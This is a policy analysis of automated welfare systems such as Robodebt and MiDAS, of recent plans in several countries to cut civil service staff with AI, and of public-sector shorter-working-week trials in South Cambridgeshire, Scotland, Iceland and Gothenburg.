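Australians on benefits reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office held only annual figures from employers. When the two did not match, an official used to investigate, often by asking the employer for pay records. The automated Robodebt system removed this step. If a person did not supply records, the system divided their annual income by 26 and treated the result as their earnings for each fortnight.

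A student might earn A$13,000 between July and December, then stop work and claim benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no income while on benefits. Averaging turns the A$13,000 into A$500 for every fortnight of the year, so the student appears to have hidden A$500 a fortnight for six months and receives a demand for repayment. Anyone with irregular work faced the same problem, and irregular work is common among people who need benefits.

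The change let the government send far more demands. Officials had looked into about 20,000 cases a year, and the automated system could start that many in a week. The checking moved from officials to the people who received the letters. Some had to find payslips several years old from employers that no longer existed.

In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully used the method to claim about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

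A royal commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, reported in 2023 that Robodebt had cost about A$971 million to run and wind up and had saved about A$406 million. The 2025 settlement added to that loss.

The agency that ran Robodebt still needed staff. During the scheme, a cap on permanent public service posts encouraged it to use contractors, and from 2017 the outsourcing company Serco supplied staff for its phone lines. In late 2023 the government announced 3,000 new staff to deal with long waits for benefits and on the phone. The hiring was a response to a general staff shortage, and Robodebt was only one part of it.

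### Michigan's fraud system

In October 2013 Michigan replaced its unemployment benefit software with a system called MiDAS, which cost about $47 million. According to press accounts, the state's unemployment agency let go about 400 people, roughly a third of its staff, around the same time.

MiDAS looked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported. Employers reported pay by the quarter, and the system could spread it over all the weeks in that quarter. Someone who lost a job halfway through then seemed to have been working while claiming benefits, much as in the Australian example. MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If the person didn't answer within about ten days, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud. The state demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times the amount, and could take the money from wages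 and tax refunds.

The state later reviewed more than 22,000 cases that MiDAS had decided without staff involvement, and 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. It reversed 44% of the cases in which staff had some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure exactly how much human checking helped. But an error rate of 44% suggests that many staff simply approved what the system had found.

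Michigan's MiDAS software wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud. Some went bankrupt or lost their homes. The state refunded about $21 million and agreed to a $20 million settlement, which a court approved in 2024. Together these nearly equalled the price of the software. In 2015 Michigan stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases by itself and gave the decisions back to staff.

Both failed systems used simple arithmetic that any trained official could have recognised as a guess, and both treated a failure to reply as an admission. The savings came largely from not checking whether the guesses were right.

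### What AI can reach that older computers could not

Older systems worked best with numbers and fixed boxes on forms. Much government work did not fit that format, which limited how many jobs computers could replace. In 1993 an average successful disability insurance claim in the United States took 155 days, according to figures cited by the Office of Technology Assessment. In that time, 26 employees worked on it for a total of 12.8 hours. They were mainly reading medical records, writing to doctors and deciding whether the claimant could work, with little typing or calculation. A contractor found little link between how automated a state's disability office was and how well it performed.

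Current AI can summarise a medical file, draft the letter to the doctor and suggest a decision with reasons. It could therefore save a good part of the 12.8 hours, which the computers of the 1990s barely reduced. For most of the 155 days, though, the file was waiting or in the post between federal and state offices. An AI agent that requested missing records the same day would shorten the wait, but software can't change the law that divides the work between the two governments.

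A language model's ability to read documents could have prevented part of the harm from Robodebt in Australia. Working out someone's income for each fortnight from old payslips took too much staff time for hundreds of thousands of cases. A language model could do most of that work cheaply, but it can make mistakes that are harder to find. Robodebt applied one faulty rule to everyone, so lawyers could identify the error and a court could rule on all the cases at once. A language model may misread one file and get the next one right, and give a convincing explanation for both. Officials would have to check a regular sample of decisions to learn how often it was wrong.

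The speed of automation may matter most for jobs. Social Security's 21% staff cut took six years, or about 4% a year, which is slow enough to achieve through retirements and resignations. The Postal Service took 16 years to install its machines. By contrast, the British government gave 20,000 people an AI assistant for a three-month trial, and a supplier can update the model behind it overnight.

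In the earlier example, an AI agent that completed three in ten benefit claims saved 26% of staff time. With 4% of staff leaving each year, shrinking the office by that much through attrition would take more than seven years. If the agent worked well within two years, managers would have to choose between compulsory redundancies and several years of surplus staff time. An office could most easily try a shorter week during those years. Earlier automation rarely created so much spare time at once.

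## What do today's plans to cut staff with AI rest on?

An AI agent that handled claims from start to finish by itself could leave an office with far more staff time than it needs. Several governments already plan to employ fewer people. Since 2025 the Netherlands, New Zealand and Canada have set targets for cutting staff, and Britain has set one for cutting running costs, which are mostly pay. All four expect AI to make the remaining staff more productive.

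Each of the four governments started from a sum of money or a ratio when it set its target for cutting staff. None appears to have built its target from the bottom up, which a government could do by testing an AI tool on real work, counting how many posts the saved time adds up to once managers have pooled it, and setting the target at that number.

| Government | Size of the cut | Basis for the number | Role of AI |
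|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 25,000 posts by 2035 | A saving of €3.5 billion a year | One of several tools, with plans due in early 2027 |
| New Zealand | About 8,700 roles | A workforce of about 1% of the population | A basic expectation across government |
| Canada | 10% of staff by 2029 | A review that asked departments for savings of up to 15% | C$1 billion over five years for IT projects |
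| Britain | 15% off running costs by 2029–30 | A budget target | Staff should leave to AI whatever it does better and faster |

### How the Netherlands arrived at 25,000 posts

Eric van der Burg, the junior minister for government reform, announced the Dutch cut on 26 October 2026. In a progress letter to parliament, *Voortgangsbrief Slagvaardige Overheid* (2026), he promised a simpler, smarter and smaller state and said a multi-year plan would follow within six months.

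The number of jobs to be cut follows from a savings target. The government wants to save €900 million a year by 2027 and €3.5 billion a year from 2035, and it equates the €3.5 billion with around 25,000 jobs, according to The Straits Times' *Dutch government plans to cut 25,000 jobs in AI-led overhaul* (2026). That is €140,000 a job, which presumably covers overheads as well as pay. In a parliamentary debate in early December, Van der Burg described saving the €3.5 billion as his main task, according to Dagblad010's *Kamer wil slagvaardige overheid, wat dat betekent niet duidelijk* (2026).

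Press reports put the cut at 15% or 16%, probably because some divide by the 168,000 people who work for the central government and others by the roughly 160,000 full-time equivalents.

One figure in the Dutch debate links the target to AI. Van der Burg cited several non-binding motions in which parliament called for AI to raise government productivity by 20%. If output per hour rose by that much, the same work would need 16.7% fewer staff, or almost 27,000 full-time posts, which is close to the target. But the 20% is a goal set by members of parliament, and no trial has measured such a gain across a government. If every Dutch official saved the 6% of their time that British Copilot users reported saving, and managers could combine all the saved time, it would free about 9,600 posts, less than two-fifths of the target.

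The timing also shows that the first savings can depend little on AI. The cabinet will present its plans for using AI in early 2027, the year by which it wants to be saving €900 million. In June 2026, the interior ministry's letter *Modernisering van de overheid* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken, 2026) still only promised to investigate how AI could help with repetitive administrative work and free staff for other tasks. The savings in that letter, €1.4 billion a year from 2030, came from the coalition agreement's budget table. The September budget then added savings from scrapping and simplifying rules, starting with €200 million in 2028, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet wil extra bezuinigen door regels te versimpelen* (2026).

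Van der Burg expects the largest gains to come from simpler policy with fewer exceptions, according to Dagblad010's *Aantal rijksambtenaren moet komende jaren met 25.000 dalen* (2026). This is plausible because each exception takes staff time on every case. In the example benefits office, an exception that takes ten minutes to check would use more time than the seven minutes the AI assistant saves per claim. The cabinet has committed to removing 500 rules a year. Even so, Van der Burg accepts that efficiency will not cover the whole cut. Darroch's *Van der Burg plans to use more AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the government will have to choose what it should be "doing less or not at all".

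Police, defence and the courts are exempt, so the rest of the government has to shrink by more than the headline figure. If the exempt areas held a fifth of the posts, the others would lose almost 20% of theirs. Van der Burg's letter mentions possible reductions of 45% or even 60% in some places, but he has not said which departments will face the cuts. The tax office and the employment benefits agency, both already under strain, will probably face cuts.

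In EenVandaag's *Hoe haalbaar is het schrappen van duizenden ambtenaren?* (2026), Frits van der Meer, an emeritus professor of public administration, says the government should have started by asking, department by department, which staff had joined in the past six years and why, and then debated what they had achieved. He points to staff shortages in prisons, court support and the agency that maintains roads and waterways. He also fears that Van der Burg overrates AI, because much government work involves direct contact with citizens and businesses.

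EenVandaag reports that the Netherlands has 70.9 civil servants per thousand inhabitants, against an EU average of 94. That comparison has little bearing on Van der Burg's plan to cut central government staff, because 70.9 per thousand would be about 1.3 million public employees, nearly eight times the central government workforce.

### Dutch staff numbers rose under the last savings target

The previous Dutch cabinet had also promised a smaller civil service. It planned to take about €1 billion a year out of ministries' budgets by 2029, in steps that began in 2025. The interior minister told parliament in *Vernieuwing van de rijksdienst* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken, 2025) that the target was purely budgetary and that each ministry would decide which tasks to reduce or stop.

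In the first six months of 2025, the workforce grew from 157,019 to 160,953 full-time equivalents, a rise of 2.5%. The agencies that deliver services, which the cabinet had wanted to spare as far as possible, accounted for 2,819 of the 3,934 extra posts. The number of policy staff hardly changed.

In *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Kisteman and Van der Burg, 2026), a written exchange between a member of parliament and the minister, Van der Burg attributes the growth of government to new tasks, such as the energy transition and compensation schemes, to more legal work, and to political decisions to strengthen defence and inspections. He also argues that the savings target helped to slow growth in 2025. The workforce was still around 160,000 at the end of the year, which is consistent with a slowdown. The target's effect is harder to check, because nobody knows how many people ministries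 would have hired without it.

The government also increases its own headcount when it replaces contractors with employees. Contractors accounted for 15.4% of staff spending in 2024, and the cabinet wants to bring this down to 10%. If ministries kept total staff spending the same and hired employees to do all the work contractors gave up, the civil service would grow by about 6%, or 10,000 posts. Replacing contractors could save money, since they usually cost more, but it would move headcount away from the target. Ministries could avoid this by dropping some of the contractors' work or giving it to AI.

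Marieke Blom, chief economist of the Dutch bank ING, told The Straits Times that more hiring had followed previous cuts. This fits the rise in central government employees from about 139,000 in 2021 to 168,000 in 2025, when every cabinet wanted fewer. To reach the new target, the government would have to cut an average of about 2,800 posts a year, after adding about 7,000 people a year for four years.

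### New Zealand, Canada and Britain

New Zealand's government announced in May 2026 that it would cut about 8,700 roles, merge departments and make the use of AI a basic expectation across the public service. The target is 55,000 full-time equivalent staff, about 1% of the population, which would be a cut of just under 14%.

In *The push for a smaller public service*, the public administration researchers Allen, Boston and Macaulay question where the 1% came from. By their figures, New Zealand had 88,000 public servants in 1985, or 2.7% of its 3.3 million people, and 35,000 in 1995, or about 1% of 3.67 million. Between those years, the government turned many of its departments into companies and separate agencies, so the ratio depends heavily on who counts as a public servant. Whichever year the government had in mind, the ratio of staff to population doesn't show how much work AI can do.

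The same researchers find that some AI trials have shown promise on narrow tasks, but they doubt that AI can support job cuts, mergers and better services all at once. The government also plans to spend less on consultants, so it could lose expertise inside and outside the public service just as it needs people to oversee the new systems. Earlier cuts by the same coalition had not shrunk the workforce, which had about 500 more full-time equivalent staff in the latest data than in 2023.

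The country's largest union, the Public Service Association, objects that no country has evidence that AI can replace staff on this scale. In its *Government Cuts* (2026), the union accuses the government of gutting the IT teams that would have to introduce the technology. Unions have an interest in opposing job cuts, but the objection about evidence is fair, because the trials described earlier did not try to run a service with fewer people.

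Canada's target for cutting staff came before its AI funding. In its November 2025 budget, the federal government planned to cut the public service from a peak of about 368,000 people to about 330,000. It had already asked departments to find savings rising to 15% over three years. The government measured the cut from the peak, so the total includes about 10,000 jobs that had gone by March 2025.

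Money for technology followed a year later, when the November 2026 budget set aside C$1 billion over five years for IT projects (Pringle, 2026, *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service*). The budget also described a new body, Digital Transformation Canada, which will bring existing digital teams together and lead the adoption of AI. The fund amounts to about C$600 a year for each remaining employee. That is roughly the price of an AI assistant with training and data clean-up, so the fund would cover little of the cost of rebuilding the systems behind pensions or taxes across the government.

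Britain's target is for spending, and estimates of its effect on jobs differ widely. Otto and Donaghy recall that Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, suggested the target could reduce headcount by 10,000, while the Institute for Government estimated 40,000. The government has told departments that staff should not spend substantial time on a task that digital tools or AI can do better, faster and to the same standard, but it has not given them a number of posts to cut.

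Reeves's successor, John Healey, returned to the subject in the October 2026 Budget. The Institute for Government responded in *John Healey needs a reality check on civil service cuts* (2026) that the chancellor needed to back up his ambitious announcements. The Treasury's account of £16 billion in efficiencies and savings for 2025–26 mentions AI in a few places but does not estimate how much it saved.

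### The United States cut first

The American government cut its staff faster than any of these plans require, and turned to AI mainly afterwards. In January 2025 President Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led in practice. The administration dismissed many recent recruits and offered others "deferred resignation", under which they stopped work within months but kept full pay until the end of September. Roughly 300,000 federal employees left that year.

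The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, shrank from 102,113 employees to 75,702 by mid-2025, a fall of 26%. The remaining staff would have had to produce 35% more per hour to do the same work. In May 2025 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told a congressional committee that better IT and the "AI boom" would help the agency collect more tax. Most of the AI tools had not yet been introduced. That summer the IRS asked some employees who had accepted deferred resignation to stay, because it had gaps in critical jobs. In November it began introducing AI agents in a few offices, including the one that handles appeals.

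Erin Collins, the National Taxpayer Advocate, who works independently inside the IRS to help people with tax problems, called the 2025 filing season one of the most successful in recent years. But most of the departing staff were still at work for much of the season, so it was a poor test of the cuts. In January 2026, Collins expected most people to file without trouble again, but she expected more difficulty for anyone whose return had a problem. The same month, the inspector general who oversees the IRS warned that the agency had hired only a small fraction of the staff it wanted for processing returns.

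A straightforward electronic return needs almost no staff time, with or without AI. Staff are needed for cases such as identity theft, missing payments and mismatched records, where delays can hold up a refund for months. A tax agency can therefore lose a quarter of its staff and still have good average results, while people with difficult cases wait much longer.

The Social Security Administration announced in February 2025 that it wanted to cut its staff from about 57,000 to 50,000. It lost 13% of its staff in the year to January 2026. Its commissioner, Frank Bisignano, who had run a payments company, promised to make up for the losses with technology, including an AI system that answers calls.

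The agency soon reported much shorter waits on its national phone line. The AI system probably helped, but in July 2025 managers had also moved about 1,000 people from local offices to the phones, who could then no longer serve visitors. The headline waiting time also left out time spent waiting for a requested callback. These figures can't show how much of the improvement came from AI rather than from moving staff.

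Otto and Donaghy treat DOGE as a warning and cite an estimate that its approach cost taxpayers at least $21.7 billion. Democratic staff of a Senate subcommittee produced the estimate and attributed $14.8 billion of it to paying about 200,000 people not to work under deferred resignation. That is about $74,000 a person, less than a year's pay and benefits for a typical federal employee. If the posts stay empty, the government will recover that money within a year or so. The estimate shows that a fast cut is expensive at first, but not that it loses money overall.

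The output lost when staff leave could matter more than the payroll savings. Tax examiners usually bring in more money than they cost, so if the IRS loses too many of them, the deficit will fall by less than the payroll savings suggest, or even rise.

### The case for automating first

Otto and Donaghy expect productivity to dip during a digital overhaul before it rises, and they argue that a government that cuts staff too early will end up paying more. During the dip, they see a "trilemma" among cost, quality and the amount of service. A government can improve quality and keep services going if it spends more for a while. If it cuts costs instead, it must either accept lower quality or offer fewer services.

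The Dutch government has partly chosen to do less, since Van der Burg accepts that some tasks must stop. This worried Mohammed Mohandis, an opposition MP, who asked in the December debate what the government would no longer do.

The example benefits office shows how much the order can matter. Suppose the office takes a year to introduce the AI agent described earlier, which completes three in ten claims, and staff lose 10% of their time that year to training, testing and correcting mistakes. New claims keep arriving at 18,500 a week.

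| | Keep 1,000 staff | Cut to 900 first |
|---|---|---|
| Claims decided each week during the year | 16,650 | 14,985 |
| Backlog after a year | 96,200 | 182,780 |
| Weeks to clear the backlog once the agent works | 15 | 45 |
| Pay saved during the year | None | AU$13 million |

A larger backlog also creates extra work, which Otto and Donaghy call "failure demand", because people who are waiting phone to ask what has happened. If one in ten of the 182,780 people waiting called each week and each call took ten minutes, answering them would occupy 82 full-time staff, offsetting most of the 100 posts the office had cut.

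The office could avoid any backlog by keeping its 1,000 employees and adding 111 temporary staff for the year, at a cost of about AU$14 million. Once the agent worked, the office could cut 262 posts and save AU$34 million a year before software costs. Those savings would cover the cost of the temporary staff in about five months.

This arithmetic strongly favours automating first if the agent works. If the project failed, the office that automated first would have wasted AU$14 million, while the office that cut first would still have a lower pay bill, though its claimants would be angry. Given the history of government IT, failure is a real possibility.

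Otto and Donaghy identify other problems that don't appear in the table. Low morale drives the most capable people to leave, and departments then hire expensive temporary staff or promote people too early. The remaining staff also lose colleagues who knew how the old system worked, and a team automating the process needs that knowledge. One civil servant in their survey described two years of "permanent reorganisation" that stifled innovation with AI. These accounts come from union members, and the report doesn't measure how common the problems are or how much they cost.

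Van der Burg seems to agree with part of this argument. *Staatssecretaris Eric van der Burg* (Van Trigt, 2026), an interview, quotes him in its headline as saying that the government must invest first and can save afterwards. His budget leaves little time between the two, since the first €900 million a year in savings is due by 2027.

### The case for a fixed target

Supporters of a fixed target reply that governments will never make the savings without one. They argue that staff absorb the time they save, and managers have good reasons to keep quiet about it. If a government waits until automation is "fully embedded", every department can claim that its systems are not quite ready. Many of these hopes are based on the Tony Blair Institute's forecast that AI could save a fifth of staff time, and the institute argues that governments can decide how quickly they get the gains.

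A large target also changes which savings managers look for. An office of 1,000 people that has to cut 1% can leave ten posts empty and otherwise carry on as before. If it has to cut 16%, it can't share out the work of 160 people among the rest, so it must drop a step, merge teams or let software complete whole cases. Otto and Donaghy partly agree, warning against "salami slicing", which means making repeated small cuts instead of acting decisively on priorities.

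But managers can meet a target for staff cuts without redesigning any work if they let queues grow or postpone work that nobody will miss for a year or two. America's Social Security Administration postponed its reviews of existing claims after its staff cuts in the 1980s. The Dutch budget target of 2025 did not force any cut in its first months. A target works better if the government also sets a standard for what the smaller workforce must deliver, such as a maximum waiting time or error rate. The Dutch interior ministry has promised a public dashboard of results and wants the reduction in staff to improve services.

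The other argument for setting a target early is that it leaves time to cut posts through retirement. Public workforces are ageing, and roughly a quarter of central government employees in the rich countries of the OECD are 55 or older. If the Dutch share is the same and these employees retire evenly over the next 12 years, about 30,000 would have left by 2035, more than the 25,000 posts the government wants to remove. The government could then reach its target without dismissing anyone if it refilled only about one in six of the retirees' posts and replaced everyone who resigned.

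A government that waits loses this opportunity. If it replaces its retirees with people in their thirties and the AI agents arrive five years later, it will have to dismiss staff, pay them to leave or keep them with too little to do. Tony Blair went further in the summer of 2026 and called for using retirements to make room for a new kind of workforce instead of retraining civil servants.

Retirements don't match the places where posts can be cut. A department can't cut 45% of its staff through retirements over nine years if only about 19% retire in that time. A good AI system in the tax office doesn't allow a prison to leave posts empty. In 2025 the Dutch interior ministry regarded retirements as a threat because they took knowledge out of the civil service when replacements were hard to recruit. It asked ministries to consider whether they needed to advertise each vacancy externally and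 to fill posts from inside the government where possible. This can move staff to where there is work, but a retrained tax clerk wouldn't have the expertise of a retired flood engineer.

Labour shortages give governments another reason to want fewer office staff. Van der Burg told parliament in May 2026 that staff are scarce and should go where they contribute directly, such as schools, health care and public safety. By this argument, even a cut that saved no money would be worthwhile if it freed people for those jobs. Few policy advisers will become nurses because a ministry has stopped hiring, so the effect is more likely to come from young people who choose another career instead of joining a ministry.

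Where offices have vacancies they can't fill, AI can take over work without displacing anybody. Suppose the benefits office has a budget for 1,000 posts but can recruit only 950 people. If an AI assistant saves 5% of their time, the office can close most of the 50 vacancies and deliver almost what it planned. The finance ministry would get a cashable saving and nobody would lose a job, but staff would not work shorter hours. This is probably the easiest AI-related cut to make. It also makes announcements of "posts removed" hard to interpret, because some of those posts may have been empty for years.

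### France rules out replacement

The French government, by contrast, has promised not to accept AI that replaces civil servants or dehumanises relations between citizens and the administration. It is still giving AI to far more staff than most governments are, so its refusal is about what happens to the saved time, not whether to use AI.

The promise is difficult to enforce because the reason for a job cut can be disputed. Suppose an official retires, the ministry leaves the post empty to save money, and colleagues handle the extra files with the AI assistant. The ministry could attribute the lost post to the budget, while a union could attribute it to AI. In July 2025 François Bayrou, then France's prime minister, proposed not replacing one in three civil servants who retired from 2027. His government fell two months later, over its budget.

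A cut proportional to the Dutch one would remove slightly more than 50,000 French posts, according to The Straits Times, although countries define civil servants differently. France has ruled out replacing officials with AI, so it gives up much of the money it could save but still has to pay for the software. Its officials have less reason to hide the time they save, provided they believe the promise. The government still has to decide how to use that time, because its promise allows both shorter hours and better service.

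## Can public services be kept up on shorter hours?

If France used the time AI saves to shorten its civil servants' working week, they would have to provide the same service in fewer hours. Several public bodies have tried this without cutting pay, mostly by reorganising the work, and their results are the best evidence of what an office could do with time saved by AI.

### South Cambridgeshire's four-day week

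South Cambridgeshire District Council collects bins, lets council homes, pays housing benefit and decides planning applications in the villages around Cambridge. It was losing planners and lorry drivers to private employers and overspending on agency workers to replace them, according to The Productivity Institute's *Local government* (2026). In January 2023 it moved its desk-based staff to a four-day week for an initial three months. Around 500 people took part, according to Jörden and Alayande's *South Cambridgeshire District Council four-day work week trial* (2023). Bin crews joined in September 2023.

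South Cambridgeshire District Council now asks staff to do 100% of their work in around 85% of their hours. It originally said 80%, but a 32-hour week is 86% of a standard 37-hour contract. Staff usually take Monday or Friday off, and teams stagger the days so the offices stay open all week.

Pink, Kamerāde and Burchell (2024), in *Four-Day Week Trial*, tested whether services had held up using 19 of the council's own performance indicators, such as the share of calls answered, and five planning statistics. They compared the 15 months to March 2024 with earlier years, in most cases back to April 2016, and allowed for seasonal changes. They repeated the analysis treating the lockdown period, April 2020 to July 2021, separately.

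With that adjustment, 11 measures improved, 11 showed no clear change and two got worse. The council answered about 7 percentage points more of its calls and decided householder planning applications a week and a half faster. But it collected 0.7 percentage points less of the rent it was owed and took seven days longer to re-let an empty home. Without the adjustment, nine measures improved and none got worse.

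The adjusted result is probably the fairer one. Re-letting took 43 days longer than normal during lockdown, and including those months in the "before" average makes any later period look good. The University of Salford's *Reports showcase four-day week performance* (2025) claims that every service held steady or improved if Covid-related variations are discounted, but in the 2024 analysis, discounting them revealed the two declines. However, the adjustment only covers the period when lockdown rules applied, so some of the decline may be a lasting effect of the pandemic.

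A second evaluation covered the 27 months to March 2025 and found that 21 of the 24 measures had improved or held steady. The other three, all in housing, had got worse: rent collection, re-letting times and tenants' satisfaction with repairs. Satisfaction with repairs had already been about 2.6 points lower in the first evaluation, but with only five quarters of data the researchers could not distinguish that from normal variation. A finding of "no significant change" therefore does not rule out a real decline.

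According to Schofield's *Can a council do five days' work in four?*, South Cambridgeshire District Council replied that an outside contractor, whose staff do not work a four-day week, does the repairs. In 2024 the council said that even the best quarter of councils took an average of 37 days to re-let a home. Its own average in the first 15 months was 29 days, so it was doing well by national standards. It has since raised its target from 17 days to 39, which will make future results look better.

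### What the 24 measures miss

The number of declines also depends on how taxes are judged. During the trial, council tax collection ran about two percentage points behind its usual pace, and business rates were slightly behind as well. Pink and colleagues reasonably counted neither as worse, since the council had caught up by the end of the financial year. But if they had judged taxes month by month, as they did rent, the adjusted analysis would have shown four declines instead of two.

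Some of the improvements began before the four-day week. The council had completed all its emergency repairs within 24 hours since 2022, and it had met its target for paying invoices since 2019–20. The regression compares the average before the trial with the average during it and does not allow for a trend, so both appear as improvements during the trial. The gains in planning are more convincing, although four of the five planning data series start only in January 2020.

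Most of the measures track speed or punctuality, not the quantity or quality of work. Twelve other indicators were unsuitable for comparison, mostly because the council had only recently introduced them. They include the share of homes with serious damp and how long families with children stay in bed and breakfast accommodation. Staff short of time may also have postponed work that no indicator covers. Some managers told Jörden and Alayande that the four-day week left little or no time to train new colleagues, and this lack of training might not affect performance for a year or two.

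### Fewer leavers and a smaller agency bill

The clearest benefits were in staffing. Before the change, the council filled only about eight in ten of the jobs it advertised. The University of Salford reports that applications then rose by more than 120% and the number of people leaving fell by more than 40%. The Productivity Institute reports a 50% rise in applications, possibly for a different period.

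The fall in turnover involved few people. In the first evaluation, turnover fell from about 2.8% of staff a quarter to 1.9%, which with just under 750 employees means a drop from about 21 leavers a quarter to 15. The Spectator's *Was this council's four-day week experiment really a success?* (2024) makes a similar objection but gives the fall as from 2.5 leavers a month to two, apparently a misreading of quarterly percentages as numbers of people.

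Filling vacancies with permanent staff saved £399,263 a year, mainly on agency workers. The saving is cashable but comes to only about £530 per employee. If employing someone costs the council £40,000 a year on average, the hours it gave up were worth about £4 million. A fall in output of little more than 1% would cancel out the saving, and the 24 measures are too imprecise to detect a fall that small.

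In *A four-day week for local government*, Calvert Jump and Garcia (2026) argue that South Cambridgeshire is a typical council and estimate what others could save by copying it. The saving would probably shrink as more councils copied it. A four-day council attracts planners partly because the neighbouring council still works five days, and that advantage disappears if every council offers four. Councils would still be more attractive than private firms that work five days.

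### What residents noticed

In early 2025 DJS Research, a market research company commissioned by the council, asked a representative sample of residents about 12 services. They saw no significant difference in nine and thought three had got worse. About 45% supported the four-day week.

Residents did not think any service had improved, even though the council was answering more calls and deciding planning applications faster. One reason may be that few people apply for planning permission in any given year. People who dislike the policy may also judge services more harshly. Satisfaction with councils was falling nationally, from 62% in 2022 to 56% in 2024, so residents might have noticed a decline even if working hours had not changed. The survey had no comparison area, so it cannot show whether the shorter hours affected residents' views.

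Anthony Browne, then the area's Conservative MP, got a much more negative result from a poll on his own website. Of 1,733 respondents, 76% opposed paying staff five days' wages for four days of work. But people who seek out such a poll tend to have strong views, so the representative survey is a better guide.

In July 2025 councillors voted 26 to 9 to make the 32-hour week permanent, according to Open Council Network's *Four-day Week Update and Future Arrangements* (2025). They did so despite pressure from ministers.

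### Scotland's 32-hour pilot

The Scottish government invited public bodies to try a 32-hour week for a year, and two took part, with 259 staff between them. The Accountant in Bankruptcy, Scotland's insolvency service, cut its full-time week from 37 hours, so its staff needed to produce about 16% more per hour to keep output the same. South of Scotland Enterprise, a development agency, cut its week from 35 hours, so its staff needed to produce about 9% more.

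*Introducing a shorter working week in Scotland's public sector* (Autonomy Institute, 2025), the evaluation of the pilot, describes how both bodies gave staff a day off each week and staggered the days so that someone was always available. Work involving several teams took place on days when everyone was in. Staff handed over their tasks before a day off and, in exceptional circumstances, could be asked to work that day in return for time off later.

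Markson (2025), in *Better wellbeing, higher productivity and lower stress*, reports that the insolvency service's three main processes took no longer than they had the year before, although it had fewer staff, and that the service saw no rise in errors. At the development agency, the share of enquiries that received a first reply within three working days fell from 94% to 92%, but staff handled more enquiries in total. The agency also grew from 138 to 141 people, so its total working hours fell by about 7%, not 9%.

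Staff were very happy with the change. At the development agency, the share who were "very satisfied" with their work-life balance rose from 4% to 84% within nine months. Sick days for psychological reasons fell from 357 to 265, but the share of working days lost to all sickness rose slightly.

The insolvency result is the stronger of the two because the cut in hours was larger and the staff did routine work that the service could time. Even so, processing times can stay steady because fewer cases come in, and the development agency's reply times don't measure the quality of its advice. The Scottish Government's *Four day working week pilot* accepts that services did not suffer, but the government has kept its standard 35-hour week.

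### Iceland and Gothenburg

Iceland ran much larger trials. Reykjavik's city council started in 2015 and the national government in 2017, and the last trial ended in 2021. About 2,500 people, more than 1% of the country's workforce, took part in offices, nurseries, social services, a hospital department and a police district. Their week fell from 40 hours to 35 or 36 on the same pay. Most worked shorter days or left early once a week, though newspapers often called this a four-day week.

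*Going Public* (2021), by Guðmundur Haraldsson and Jack Kellam, found that services and productivity held steady or improved in most of the workplaces, and that staff had less stress. Some of the trials had comparison groups. Shepherd and Oatway (2024), in *Shaping Public Sector Transformation*, cite a 2018 study of four Icelandic organisations in which staff on shorter hours reported much less conflict between work and home than staff whose hours had not changed. That is good evidence about wellbeing, but not about whether services held up.

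In February 2015 the Swedish city of Gothenburg cut the working day of 68 assistant nurses at Svartedalen, a municipal care home for older people, from eight hours to six on full pay. Another care home kept its usual hours for comparison. Over nearly two years, the Svartedalen nurses felt healthier, took less sick leave and organised more activities with residents.

The home had to hire 17 more people, at a cost of about 12 million kronor (roughly US$1.3 million). If all 68 nurses had worked full time, cutting each nurse's shift by two hours would have removed 136 hours of work, and 17 new colleagues on six-hour shifts would have replaced 102 of them. Lower sick leave may have covered some of the rest. The national government spent less on unemployment benefit, but the city paid the wages and did not extend the trial.

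| Trial | Who took part | Cut in full-time hours | Comparison | Result for the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Cambridgeshire, from 2023 | About 500 desk staff, later bin crews | 37 to 32 a week | The council's own earlier results | 21 of 24 measures held or improved |
| Scotland, 2023–25 | 259 staff at two public bodies | 37 or 35 to 32 a week | The year before | Processing times held, replies within target fell by two points |
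| Iceland, 2015–21 | About 2,500 public employees | 40 to 35 or 36 a week | Similar workplaces, in some trials | Held or improved in most workplaces |
| Gothenburg, 2015–16 | 68 assistant nurses | 8 to 6 a day | Another care home | More activities for residents, with 17 extra staff |

### Where the time came from

A council tenant in South Cambridgeshire asked Schofield, "You've lost eight hours a week. How can you make that up?" The loss on a 37-hour contract is five hours, which is still a lot to make up.

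Much of it came from changing how people worked together. Icelandic workplaces shortened meetings or replaced them with emails, while some teams in South Cambridgeshire replaced emails with phone calls. Managers in South Cambridgeshire also set agendas before meetings, delegated more and shared their diaries so that colleagues could cover for each other. The Scottish bodies set aside periods for uninterrupted work.

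The council also admits that the work is "more intense". Daiga Kamerāde, one of its evaluators, argues that rested staff concentrate better, but some of the gain may just be extra effort. Shepherd and Oatway point to research on France's 35-hour week suggesting that harder work can offset the health benefits of shorter hours. Staff in the Scottish trial reported the opposite, with work stress at the insolvency service falling by 18%.

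Lower sickness can make up for little of the time lost to shorter hours. The council's leader said in October 2023 that sickness had fallen by a third since January (Cambridge City Council, *Statement on South Cambridgeshire District Council's continuing four day week trial*, 2023), but Pink and colleagues later found no significant change over the full 15 months. Office staff took about six and a half sick days each in 2023–24, and a 32-hour week gives them the equivalent of about 30 extra days off a year, so even if nobody had been ill, the council would have recovered only about a fifth of the lost time.

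Lower turnover also helps only a little. If the council loses three months of work each time someone leaves, 24 fewer leavers a year would save six years of work, less than 1% of its capacity. Filling long-standing vacancies may matter more. Each employee worked fewer hours, but the council gained hours from people in posts that had been empty. Agency workers had covered some of those posts, so the net gain is unclear, but total working hours probably fell by a smaller percentage than each employee's contracted hours.

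There is no good evidence that AI helped maintain services in the trials of shorter hours. The South Cambridgeshire trial began five weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and one manager there told Jörden and Alayande that "we are using digital tools in a quite basic way". Another said Microsoft Planner, a program for sharing task lists, was a "big turning point". Councillors discussed AI only as something for the future. In Scotland, staff mentioned digitalising processes and using task software, but the Autonomy Institute does not single out AI. Most of the Icelandic trials and all of the Swedish one took place before generative AI was available.

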